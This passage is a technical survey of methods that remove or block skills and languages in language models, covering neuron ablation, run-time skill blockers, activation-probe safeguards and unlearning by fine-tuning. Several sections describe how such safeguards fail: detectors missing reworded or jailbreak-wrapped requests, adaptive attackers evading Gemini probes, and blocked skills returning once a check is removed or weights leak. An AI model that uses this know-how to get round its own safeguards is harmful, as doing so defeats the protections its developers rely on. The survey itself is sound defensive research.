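LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. As in the work on programming languages, the method measures the share of tokens in each language on which a neuron is active, rescales these shares to add up to 1, and computes their entropy, −Σ *q* log *q*, where *q* is a rescaled share. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and counted a neuron as active if its activation was above zero.

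Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of French tokens, 2% of Chinese tokens and 2% of Vietnamese tokens. The shares add up to 0.34, so:

- rescaled shares: 0.882, 0.059 and 0.059
- entropy: 0.110 + 0.167 + 0.167 = 0.444

A neuron that is equally active in all three languages has an entropy of log 3, or about 1.10. The method selects the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

Rescaling discards the overall level of activity. A neuron active on 0.3% of French tokens and 0.02% of the others would also score 0.444, despite rarely being active. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a neuron to be active on an unusually large share of tokens in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all the shares, which is 0.515 in Meta's LLaMA-2 70B. The neuron in the example wouldn't qualify, but one with shares of 0.60, 0.04 and 0.04 would.

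The method counts a neuron toward every language in which it passes the threshold. It found about 23,000 language-specific neurons among the 2.29 million feed-forward neurons in LLaMA-2 70B. The totals for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, so each selected neuron counted toward 1.5 languages on average. English had only 836, while the other six languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,200 each.

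The choice of languages also affects the result, as Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. A neuron that is active on both Spanish and Portuguese looks specific to Spanish if the researchers don't test Portuguese.

### What LLaMA-2 70B lost

Tang and colleagues set the activations of one language's neurons to zero and measured perplexity in every language. Perplexity rose mainly in the target language, and they describe the effect on the others as negligible, except in related pairs such as Chinese and Japanese. They also tried several other ways of choosing neurons, but none separated the languages as clearly. For example, choosing neurons by the average size of their activations, instead of how often they activated, produced a set of Indonesian neurons that were also needed for Spanish.

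The damage to other languages is much larger in the model's written answers. Tang and colleagues translated a set of general questions into six languages and had GPT-4 grade LLaMA-2 70B's answers from 1 to 10. The first row of the table shows the intact model's grades, and the other rows show the change in each grade.

| Neurons disabled | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
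|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (grade) | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
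| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

On average, a language lost 1.39 points when the researchers disabled its own neurons and 0.63 points, nearly half as much, when they disabled another language's. Disabling random neurons left the average almost unchanged, although individual scores moved by up to 0.26. Perplexity probably understates the damage here, as it can with code.

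Disabling one language's neurons sometimes harms a similar language about as much. Disabling the Spanish neurons lowered the grade for French by 1.62 points, slightly more than the 1.50 for Spanish itself. Disabling the Japanese neurons lowered Chinese by 1.09 points and Japanese by 1.02, though Japanese started closer to the lowest possible grade of 1 and so had less room to fall. About a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese are the same, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the languages' shared characters.

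Disabling the Vietnamese neurons lowered the French and Spanish scores each by slightly more than the Vietnamese score, which is harder to explain. The shared Latin alphabet may be part of the reason. Disabling the neurons of one of the four languages that use it lowered the scores of the other three by 0.87 points on average, and those of Chinese and Japanese by only 0.37. Japanese's low starting score accounts for some of that gap, but Chinese started higher than any of the four and still lost only 0.60 points.

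### Neurons that several languages share

Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, argue that two categories, language-specific and general, are too few. They reserve "language-specific" for neurons that are highly active in only one language, and call neurons "language-related" if they are highly active in several languages but not all. Their method ranks neurons by

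score = LAPE − λ · max *p*ₖ

and keeps the lowest 1%. Here *p*ₖ is the share of tokens in language *k* on which the neuron is active. The second term favours neurons that are very active in at least one language, and λ sets how much this counts. They then count the languages in which each neuron's activity is in the top 5%. With ten languages, a count of 1 means specific, 2 to 9 means related, and 10 means general.

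They applied this to MistralMathOctopus, a 7-billion-weight model for solving mathematics problems in many languages. On average, each language other than English had 613 specific neurons and 2,006 related ones, which means it shared more than three-quarters of its neurons with other languages. Disabling both kinds lowered accuracy in the target language more than disabling the specific neurons alone. Accuracy in other languages fell only slightly, perhaps because each language shares a few neurons with each of many others rather than a large number with one.

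This looks more selective than the result for LLaMA-2 70B, but an answer counts as correct only if the number is right and the text is in the right language. A model that understood and solved a Swahili problem but answered in English would score zero. The large drop in the target language may therefore occur more because the model answers in a different language than because it can no longer understand the problems.

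English was different in that it had only 46 specific and 603 related neurons, and disabling them hardly affected the model's performance in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that English relies on neurons that nearly every language uses, which their method classes as general. If so, removing English from such a model would probably damage all its other languages.

Spill would be easy to predict if related languages always shared the most neurons, but the evidence on this is mixed:

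- Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, found more overlap within language families in two 7-billion-weight models, Vicuna and Mistral. In BLOOMZ, a model for 46 languages, there was much less overlap of any kind.
- Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, picked 2,000 neurons for each of six languages and found an overlap of less than 5% for every pair. In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, French and Chinese had 93 neurons in common, but Chinese and Japanese only 27.
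- *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites an earlier finding that similar languages may not share many neurons in models like BLOOM.

These studies define a language's neurons differently, which may explain much of the disagreement. The training data could matter too. Nearly 90% of LLaMA-2's data is English, while BLOOM's data is more balanced, so LLaMA-2's other languages may have to share the little capacity left over.

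*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) supports the idea of a common core with smaller adjustments for each language. The study tested how well a model's internal activity predicts brain activity in native speakers. Disabling the weights specific to one language weakened the prediction most for speakers of that language, but disabling the core that all languages use had a larger effect. English and French overlapped more with each other than either did with Chinese.

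### Early, middle and late layers

Language-specific neurons are mostly near the start and end of the network. In LLaMA-2 70B, which has 80 layers, the second layer contains about 7,000 of them, while layers 5 to 47 contain about 100 each. A common explanation is that the early layers convert text from any language into a shared representation close to English, the middle layers work on that representation, and the last layers convert the result back.

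Zhao and colleagues tested this account by disabling neurons in different groups of layers. They measured a neuron's importance to a text by how much the layer's output changes without it:

importance = ‖output without the neuron − output with it‖₂

The method assigns a neuron to a language if the neuron's importance exceeds a threshold on every document in that language, even if the neuron is also important to other languages. It covers both the attention and feed-forward parts of the model.

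Disabling about 0.13% of all neurons in this way almost eliminated the models' ability to summarise news articles in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The average score, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell from 26.6 to 0.37 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 0.21 in Mistral. Disabling the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. This is the most complete loss of a language in any of these studies, but the comparison doesn't include English, so the loss may partly reflect general damage to the models.

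The tests on separate layers do include English, and their results suggest that general damage was part of the effect. The table shows accuracy on XQuAD, a reading test, with the other languages averaged.

| Language neurons disabled | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other languages | Mistral, English | Mistral, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 53.9% | 57.1% | 55.6% |
| Early layers | 56.5% | 46.0% | 56.2% | 48.3% |
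| Middle layers | 40.9% | 38.6% | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Last layers | 57.9% | 52.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Random, early layers | 57.8% | 53.9% | 58.1% | 55.5% |

Disabling neurons in the early layers reduced reading scores in the other languages by 13–15% and hardly changed English scores. In Vicuna's middle layers, neurons that the method assigned to German, Chinese or Spanish mattered just as much to English. The early-layer result probably looks a little better than it should, because Zhao and colleagues used Chinese scores on this same test to decide where the early layers end.

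In the middle layers, most of the damage to English seems to come from disabling neurons in the attention part. On a test of common-sense questions, disabling Vicuna's language neurons there lowered the English score from 57.8% to 33.7%. Disabling those in the feed-forward part left it at 57.5% and lowered the other languages' scores by only 2 points.

Disabling the language neurons everywhere except in the attention part of the middle layers had the most selective effect on mathematics problems. Mistral's score in other languages fell from 26.3% to 18.3%, while its English score stayed at about 46%. However, these scores are noisy. Disabling random neurons in Mistral's middle layers lowered the English score to 39.2%, nearly as much as disabling the language neurons there (38.2%).

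Disabling neurons in only the last layers had little effect even on writing. Summary scores in the other languages fell by about 1 point in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral. The models therefore lost nearly all ability to summarise only when neurons were disabled throughout the network, including neurons needed for English.

### Understanding, writing or choosing a language

A model that gives no usable answer to a Japanese question may have lost the ability to understand Japanese or to write it. It may also have kept both abilities and started answering in another language. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using most scores, but they sometimes can by reading the answers.

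Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, looked separately for neurons that bring a language into the shared representation and neurons that take the result back out. They averaged the internal vectors of many sentences in a given layer to find a central point *C*, then scored each neuron by how far its output moves a vector *x* towards that point:

score = average of [cos(*x* + *n*ᵤ*w*ₒᵤₜ,ᵤ, *C*) − cos(*x*, *C*)]

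Here cos is cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. For input-side neurons (layers 1 to 20), *C* is the average over matching sentences in English and the other language. For output-side neurons (layers 21 to 32), it is the average for the other language alone. Tezuka and Inoue disabled the top 1,000 neurons of either kind, about 0.2% of the total, in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

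With the output-side neurons disabled, Llama 3 often wrote gibberish, but sometimes it gave a sensible answer in the wrong language. When asked in Japanese to write an email apologising for a missed deadline, it wrote the email in English. Aya was asked a question about climate change in Japanese and answered in Chinese. When Mistral was asked in Italian for an email complaining to a seller about damaged goods, the intact model replied in Italian as if it were the seller's support team. The altered model wrote the requested complaint, but in English.

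In these cases the model clearly still understood the question. Tezuka and Inoue read 50 answers per language, relying on machine translation for Dutch, Korean and Italian. They don't report how many answers showed this understanding, so it's unclear how often it survives.

*Language-Specific Neurons* gives a similar example. Tang and colleagues disabled the neurons for Simplified Chinese and asked the model to describe its feelings on the summit of Everest. It replied, in a mix of Traditional Chinese characters and English, that it was a climber and felt excited. They present this as a severe loss of ability in Simplified Chinese, but the model still understood a question written in Simplified Chinese and mostly stayed on topic.

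Experiments that switch neurons on also suggest that many of them influence the choice of language. LLaMA-2 70B could already write Indonesian and Vietnamese, but it often answered questions in those languages in a different one. When Tang and colleagues raised the activations of each language's neurons to their usual level for that language, the share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian rose from 40% to 99%, while the quality grade rose only from 4.16 to 4.28. For Vietnamese, the share rose from 60% to 97% and the grade fell slightly.

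Kojima and colleagues got similar results by fixing 2,000 neurons at their typical values for one language and letting the model write without a prompt. The share of texts in the chosen language, averaged over six languages, rose from 9.3% to 88.3% in XGLM-564M, but only from 14.5% to 35.7% in Llama 2 7B. They also asked Llama 2 to translate an English sentence without naming the target language. The unaltered model repeated the sentence, but with the German neurons fixed it produced a German translation.

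Half of these 2,000 neurons were the ones whose high activity best indicated the chosen language, and the other half were the ones whose low activity best indicated it. In the multilingual model BLOOM, fixing only the active half for Chinese lowered the share of Chinese texts from 6% to 1%, while fixing only the quiet half raised it to 89%. LAPE looks for neurons that are unusually active in a language, so it would miss many of the quiet ones.

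A model can also fall back on one language after another as each is disabled. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) describes an experiment that disabled the neurons of widely used languages one by one in Llama 3.1 8B. Once the disabled languages included Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, the model used Russian, Arabic and Chinese more often.

Higher perplexity on Chinese text doesn't show whether a model has lost the ability to predict Chinese or only the ability to stay in Chinese. Suppose that disabling the Chinese neurons makes a model give 90% of its probability to English tokens at every step and divide the remaining 10% among Chinese tokens in the same proportions as before. Each correct Chinese token is then a tenth as likely, so perplexity on Chinese text is ten times as high. But the model still ranks Chinese tokens as it did before, and blocking all English tokens would fully restore its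 Chinese.

Mondal and colleagues came closer to testing understanding alone. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of a task, zeroed the LAPE neurons of another language and tested the models in that language. In one task, XNLI, the model only has to label whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so it can succeed without writing in the language. They scored the other task, XQuAD, by the share of answers that exactly matched the reference.

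| Model | Language | XNLI | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Vietnamese | 80.5% → 79.8% | 41% → 32% |
| Llama 3.1 | Hindi | 75.0% → 74.4% | 38% → 23% |
| Mistral Nemo | Vietnamese | 80.5% → 79.2% | 39% → 13% |
| Mistral Nemo | Hindi | 76.1% → 74.9% | 38% → 22% |

Perplexity rose considerably, but the models could still judge how two sentences were related, which is the task in XNLI. Mondal and colleagues conclude that zeroing these neurons doesn't significantly harm performance. That fits the XNLI scores but not the scores on XQuAD, which requires exact answers. Understanding probably survived in part, since exact answers may need more precise processing than a choice among XNLI's three labels.

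Their results also cast doubt on whether LAPE finds the definitive set of neurons for a language. They tried a second method, which ranks neurons by how often their activation exceeds a high percentile, and it selected largely different neurons for the same languages. Zeroing these neurons hardly changed Llama's XQuAD scores, which went from 41% to 42% in Vietnamese and from 56% to 55% in Chinese.

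Mondal and colleagues argue that setting a neuron to zero may not truly switch it off. Setting neurons to the 10th percentile of their usual activations often did more harm than setting them to zero, and in one set of tests on Mistral Nemo it reduced XQuAD scores to 0% in all three languages. But holding many neurons at unusually low values could also damage a model in ways unrelated to language, so the greater harm doesn't make this a better way to switch off a language.

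Tezuka and Inoue's input-side neurons are better candidates for the neurons Llama 3 uses to understand a language. On factual questions that the model had originally answered fairly well, disabling them cut the average score from 0.64 to 0.15 in Italian and from 0.64 to 0.23 in Dutch, but only from 0.64 to 0.58 in Korean. Disabling random neurons in the same layers lowered scores by at most 0.04. With the input-side neurons disabled, Llama 3 also scored exactly 0% on a multiple-choice exam in Japanese, Korean and French, well below chance. It had apparently stopped producing valid answers, and its longer texts were gibberish, so its failures don't show that it had stopped understanding.

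Aya's results are more informative because its writing stayed mostly coherent. Its exam score fell from 32.1% to 23.7% in French and from 26.5% to 16.9% in Japanese. This looks like a partial loss of understanding or reasoning that was not limited to one language. In Llama 3, Dutch and Italian shared about 860 of their 1,000 input-side neurons and about 675 of their 1,000 output-side neurons. Disabling one language's input-side neurons disturbed the model's internal activity in other languages about as much as disabling those languages' own input-side neurons.

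A cleaner experiment would test understanding, writing and choice of language separately in the same altered model. Researchers could test understanding by asking questions in Japanese and accepting answers in English. They could test writing by allowing only Japanese tokens and grading the text, and test choice by letting the model answer in any language and recording which one it uses. They should also run these tests in other languages, because the input-side results suggest that understanding is the hardest of the three to remove from one language alone.

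### Languages with little training data, and retraining

Evidence on languages with little training data is limited. Indonesian and Vietnamese made up only 0.03% and 0.08% of LLaMA-2's training data, the smallest shares of the seven languages that Tang and colleagues studied. They were also the hardest to suppress. Disabling each language's own neurons lowered the grade by 42% for Indonesian and 36% for Vietnamese, compared with 53–60% for the other four languages tested, counting only points above the minimum grade of 1. A model may rely more on shared neurons for a language that was rare in its training data, but with only six languages this pattern could easily be chance. Urdu, another language with little data, also had only a small drop in its XNLI score in Mondal and colleagues' tests, from 70.0% to 68.5% in Llama 3.1.

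These studies provide little evidence about how quickly a disabled language would return with retraining. Zeroing activations while the model runs doesn't change its weights, so the language returns as soon as researchers stop. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned language-specific neurons, but in an intact model. Training on 400 documents per language raised Mistral's average score across four tasks by about 2 points in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic and Swahili. Its English score rose by 3.5 points without any English documents, which would be odd if the neurons were specific to the other languages. A relearning test would have to start with the neurons disabled and compare the model with one that had never learned the language. Lee and colleagues made that comparison after training a model to forget Korean.

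## Blocking a skill while the model runs

Li and colleagues used two methods that act on a model's feed-forward neurons while it answers, without changing its weights. Neuron Adjust alters some of the neurons' values, and Key Space Detection stops the answer if the values resemble those that an unwanted skill produces. Neither method needs training, and setting them up on Llama 3 8B took less than 15 minutes on a single graphics processor.

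### Neuron Adjust

To remove coding and keep mathematics, the researchers first run the model on MBPP's programming tasks (the forget set) and GSM8K's word problems (the retain set). They record each neuron's value just before the nonlinear function *g*. For each neuron, they then fit one normal distribution to its values on the forget set (mean μ_F, standard deviation σ_F) and another to its values on the retain set (mean μ_R, standard deviation σ_R).

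When the model later produces a value *v*, the method calculates how likely that value is under each distribution. If it is more likely under the retain distribution, nothing changes. Otherwise the method replaces it, with probability *p*_F / (*p*_F + *p*_R), by

*v*′ = μ_R − σ_R · (*v* − μ_F) / σ_F

Suppose a neuron has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 on code, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on mathematics. A new value of 4 has a likelihood of 0.242 under the code distribution and 0.027 under the mathematics distribution, so the method has about a 90% chance of replacing it. The value is one standard deviation above the code mean, so its replacement is one standard deviation below the mathematics mean, or −2. Li and colleagues describe this reversal as an adaptive penalty. The more strongly a neuron responds to code, the lower its new value.

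The method adjusts only the neurons whose two means differ most. In the experiments on code and mathematics, these were the top 0.5%, 1.5% or 3%. It treats each neuron separately, which can damage unrelated abilities. A question about medieval history resembles neither dataset, but some of the neuron values it produces will happen to be more likely under the code distribution, and the method will probably change those.

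### Key Space Detection

The second method considers all the neurons in a layer together. Li and colleagues run the model on the forget set and record the activations at the last token of each query. For every neuron *i* they compute the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ. A new query counts as an example of the skill if

|*n*ᵢ − μᵢ| < ασᵢ for every neuron *i*

This condition defines a box with one dimension per neuron, and α sets its size. The method checks the activations at every step of the answer. If they fall inside the box, it stops the model and returns the message "Your query is not valid." Otherwise the model continues exactly as it would without the method.

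In a hypothetical layer of two neurons, neuron 1's activation on coding queries has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and neuron 2's has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. With α = 3, the box runs from 1.4 to 2.6 for neuron 1 and from 0.2 to 0.8 for neuron 2.

| New query | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 0.6 | inside the box, declined |
| B | 2.3 | 0.9 | outside the box, answered |

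Query B is not blocked because of a single neuron. Raising α to 5 would widen the second range to 0–1.0 and block query B too, along with more queries unrelated to code.

Li and colleagues drew such a box around the GSM8K training problems in the last layer of Llama 3 8B and gradually enlarged it by raising α. At α = 15, the box contained nearly all the mathematics queries. Between 15 and 20, it contained all of them and none of the coding queries from MBPP. Above 20, it also contained a few coding queries.

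That gap is wide, but the researchers drew the box using the same mathematics queries that fall inside it. The two datasets also look very different, since GSM8K contains short word problems and MBPP contains requests for Python functions. The gap therefore shows that the model's activity distinguishes GSM8K from MBPP, but not that mathematics has a region of its own.

The box had to extend to about 15 standard deviations from the mean, so some neurons must have far more extreme values than a normal distribution would plausibly produce. With about 14,000 neurons in the layer and about 7,500 problems, even the most extreme normally distributed activation would probably lie within 6 standard deviations of its mean. Neuron Adjust assumes normal distributions for a closely related quantity, so its likelihoods may also be rough.

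### How much of each skill was left

The researchers tested both methods on Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. On most tasks, Key Space Detection lowered the target skill's score by over 80% and other scores by less than 10%. Neuron Adjust removed more of the target skill as it adjusted more neurons. It had little effect on MMLU, but slightly reduced coding ability when the target was mathematics. Unlike selective pruning, both methods could remove coding while keeping mathematics.

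Reporting the best of three runs probably inflates Neuron Adjust's results more than Key Space Detection's, because it is random whether Neuron Adjust changes a value. The researchers also chose α so that Key Space Detection removed at least as much of the target skill as Neuron Adjust did at its best, and they say they have no efficient automatic way to set α. Someone using Key Space Detection on a new skill would have to find a good value by trial and error.

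Key Space Detection can block several skills at once, using one box for each. Li and colleagues tried this with mathematics and coding in Llama 3 70B. MBPP+ is a version of the coding benchmark MBPP with 35 times as many test cases.

| Test | Original model | Both skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.5% | 8.1% |
| MBPP | 61.1% | 0.5% |
| MBPP+ | 51.1% | 0.5% |
| MMLU | 64.9% | 64.8% |

A blocked query scores zero and an unblocked one gets the model's usual answer, so the remaining score shows how often the detector missed. It missed about 17% of the mathematics problems that the model could solve and less than 1% of the coding tasks.

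The overall MMLU score fell by only 0.1 points, although a model that had really lost both skills should do worse on the mathematics and computer science questions. The detector must therefore have let nearly all of these questions through. It had apparently learned to recognise word problems like those in GSM8K and programming tasks like those in MBPP, which look different from multiple-choice questions on the same subjects.

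### Seven languages

Li and colleagues also tried to remove one language at a time from Llama 3 8B. Their data came from MLQA, a set of questions about short passages in English, Spanish, Hindi, German, Chinese, Vietnamese and Arabic. They used the passages in the target language as the forget set, and Neuron Adjust changed 5% of the neurons.

Neuron Adjust worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi. When the target was German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, the scores of one or more other languages also fell significantly. The researchers suggest that the model relies on a shared set of neuron values for these languages. LAPE caused similar damage in LLaMA-2 70B.

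Key Space Detection was more selective. According to Li and colleagues, it lowered the target language's score by more than 60% for most languages and the other languages' scores by less than 12%. MMLU fell by less than 5% with either method. A loss of 60% is modest for a method that returns a fixed message whenever it detects the target, because the model kept up to 40% of its original score on questions the detector missed. The boxes for languages evidently missed more of their target questions than the box for code did. This experiment is also a weaker test of language ability than the work on language neurons, since a model that declines a question in Hindi may still have understood it.

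### Is this removal?

Key Space Detection detects a kind of question and declines to answer it. It does little damage to other skills because any query it doesn't flag gets the original model's answer. But anyone who has the weights can recover the skill by running the model without the check. In the terms Yoon and colleagues propose, this would be refusal. Neuron Adjust goes a little further by changing the calculation that produces the answer, but switching it off also restores the skill completely.

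A later method of the same type makes the trade-off explicit. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe ARIA, which also leaves the weights unchanged. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the model's activity into a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. A simple detector reads those features, and when it recognises unwanted content the model answers "I don't know." If the detector misses a share ε_F of unwanted cases and raises a false alarm on a share ε_R of the others, then

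- average leakage ≤ ε_F × the largest possible leakage
- average collateral loss ≤ ε_R × the largest possible loss

The proof assumes that the fixed reply reveals nothing, and the same reasoning applies to Key Space Detection. Blocking the skill then depends entirely on the detector, whose error rates hold only for queries like those used to measure them.

ARIA reduced two small models' accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from about 32% to exactly 0%. A model that had lost the knowledge would guess and score about 25%, so a score of zero suggests the models declined to answer rather than forgot the material. One of the models, Gemma 3 1B, also dropped from 35.9% to 34.5% on MMLU, losing about an eighth of its original 11-point margin above chance.

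One argument for counting such methods as unlearning is that the usual tests don't distinguish them from fine-tuning. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) found that simple prompting and filtering gave results comparable to fine-tuning, and called for measures that separate the two. Tests that examine more than the model's answers can do this. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) compared two responses to the same detector, using TOFU's invented authors. One added an instruction to refuse, and the other rotated the model's internal activity away from the unwanted content. Forgetting was scored from the probability the model still gave to the true answers, with higher scores meaning more forgotten. The instruction scored 0.13 and the rotation 0.68.

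Key Space Detection would presumably do badly on this test, because the model still computes the same probabilities and the fixed message only replaces its output. The rotation also leaves the content in the weights. Turani and colleagues recommend their method only for models whose weights stay private, and regard it as a complement to changing the weights when a developer releases them.

A provider that keeps the weights private may only need to block a skill, and can benefit from keeping it in the model. The AI company Anthropic does this with two products that are the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while approved organisations can use Mythos for legitimate work in those fields. If Anthropic had removed the skills from the weights, it would have needed two models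 to offer both products.

Even so, blocking has a downside for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers the first versions of the two models, explains that a weaker model answers the queries that the safeguards catch. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. Using Anthropic's figures, the blogger paddo reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026) that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks that involved no cybersecurity. This is the kind of collateral loss that the ARIA bound describes, here affecting a neighbouring skill.

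Private weights can also leak. Anyone who steals them can use a blocked skill in full, whereas a skill that the developer has trained or pruned away would take at least some effort to recover.

### Coding tasks phrased differently

Li and colleagues tested Key Space Detection on new MBPP tasks, but not on coding requests in a different style. MBPP+ checks the model's programs more strictly but doesn't vary how the requests are worded. A user might instead paste in a broken script, describe the program in Spanish or ask for a spreadsheet formula. The method is likely to miss such requests, because a query falls outside the box if even one neuron is out of range. The box may also enclose unrelated queries, since, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, the queries for a skill may form an irregular shape.

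The closest evidence comes from detectors of harmful requests. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested simple classifiers trained on the model's activity at the last token in the last layer, which Key Space Detection also uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, one classifier was 99.5% accurate on requests from the datasets it was trained on. On two unfamiliar sets of harmful requests, it detected only 29% of one and 42% of the other.

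The classifiers had learned the phrasing of the requests. Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A classifier for the same model wrongly flagged 79% of the harmless versions of one dataset, but only 4% after the researchers paraphrased them. Code is easier to recognize than harmfulness, so a coding detector might do better. But a detector that learned the wording of MBPP would be enough to explain Li and colleagues' results, including the unchanged MMLU score.

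Later run-time methods have coped better with reworded questions, though on narrower targets. ARIA's score on the cybersecurity questions stayed at 0% when Li, Duan and colleagues disguised keywords, reordered parts of the questions and added role-play. But part of this robustness may come from a cue unrelated to cybersecurity. One feature behind ARIA's false alarms responded to confident openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the forget set. Li, Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned the models further and recovered almost nothing, but they kept the detector in place throughout, so this didn't test what remained in the weights.

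Turani and colleagues' detector compares the text of a query with groups of unwanted examples. It flagged 86% of questions about the invented authors, and 74% when the researchers wrapped the questions in seven kinds of jailbreak prompt, which are designed to get around a model's safeguards. *CURaTE (2026)* describes a similar approach that declines queries closely matching stored examples. This kind of matching suits facts, because a question about an author usually has to mention the author or a book, whereas a request for a program may share no words with any stored example.

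Google DeepMind has faced these problems in a public product. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests closely resemble defensive security work and, to a lesser degree, ordinary coding. Classifiers trained on short prompts failed on long ones, where a harmful passage may be a small part of the text. Classifiers that used the highest-scoring passage instead of the average worked better. Sending the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to a full language model improved results further. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the detector still succeeded about as often as before.

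## Training a skill away

Unlike blocking a skill at run time, further training changes the weights themselves, so a user has no filter to switch off. Most training methods minimise a sum of two terms:

total loss = *L*(forget) + λ · *L*(retain)

The first term is low when the model fails on the forget set, and the second is low when the model still does well on the retain set. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the second term. The methods differ mainly in what counts as failure on the forget set.

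### What each method does to 12 × 34

Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to the correct token, 408, after "12 × 34 =", and researchers want it to stop multiplying but keep adding. Lee and colleagues tried gradient difference, maximum entropy and representation misdirection on this kind of task.

Gradient difference (GradDiff) maximizes the ordinary training loss on multiplication and minimizes it on addition. For a multiplication problem whose answer is 408, the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to 408. The loss is 0.1 at the start, 6.9 when *p* has fallen to one in a thousand, and 20.7 at one in a billion. Because the loss has no upper limit, training keeps lowering *p* long after the model has stopped answering 408, which can damage weights that other skills need. The method also doesn't determine what replaces 408. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It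 Matters* (2026) points out that lowering the probability of the right token doesn't guarantee that the model becomes uncertain. It could become just as confident in 407 or in nonsense.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a gentler version. If *r* is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability, the forget term is

(2/β) · log(1 + *r*^β)

This approaches zero as *r* falls, so the push against 408 eventually fades. The constant β sets how soon.

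Maximum entropy trains the model to give every possible token the same probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 408, 407 and "Tuesday" would each get 0.001%. The loss measures the distance between the model's distribution *P* and a uniform one, which *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) shows to be

log *K* − *H*(*P*)

where *K* is the size of the vocabulary and *H* is the entropy. It can't exceed log *K*, here about 11.5, and it reaches zero when the model guesses uniformly. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026) credits these limits with keeping training stable. But a model that had never learned to multiply would probably still answer with a number, so uniform guessing is not a good imitation of one.

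Representation misdirection (RMU) changes the model's internal activity instead of its answer. At a chosen layer, it moves the vector *M*(*t*) of every token in the forget text towards one random direction *u*, by minimising

Σₜ ‖*M*(*t*) − *c* · *u*‖²

where *c* sets the length of the target vector. The retain term keeps the vectors for addition problems close to their original values. If this worked perfectly, the later layers would receive the same vectors for 12 × 34 as for 47 × 83 and could calculate neither product. What the model would write instead is left open.

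A different approach reverses the training that would improve the skill. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed it in 2022 in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on correct multiplications and record how much each weight changes. These changes form the task vector τ. They then subtract a multiple of it from the original weights θ₀, which *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) writes as

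θ = θ₀ − ατ

Fine-tuning a copy of the model makes 408 more likely, so reversing the change should make it less likely. But the copy also learns whatever else its examples have in common, such as writing a bare number after an equals sign. Subtracting what it learned could therefore damage addition too.

### Removing coding by repeated subtraction

*Reveal and Release*, from September 2025, describes the most complete removal of coding by training. The researchers used Llama 3 8B Instruct and had the model generate its own forget data, because outside examples may not match how it represents the skill. They gave it MBPP prompts and searched for instructions that produced correct and varied answers. This yielded 1,009 answers, compared with 374 reference solutions in the original training data. They used GSM8K training problems as the retain data because Li and colleagues had found that coding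 and mathematics share neurons.

The researchers trained a small set of extra weights on the forget data and subtracted four times those weights from the model. Next, they trained another set on GSM8K and added it to repair the model's mathematical ability. Finally, they trained a new set on the forget data and subtracted 0.4 times those weights. The table compares the outcome with two alternatives.

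| Method | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
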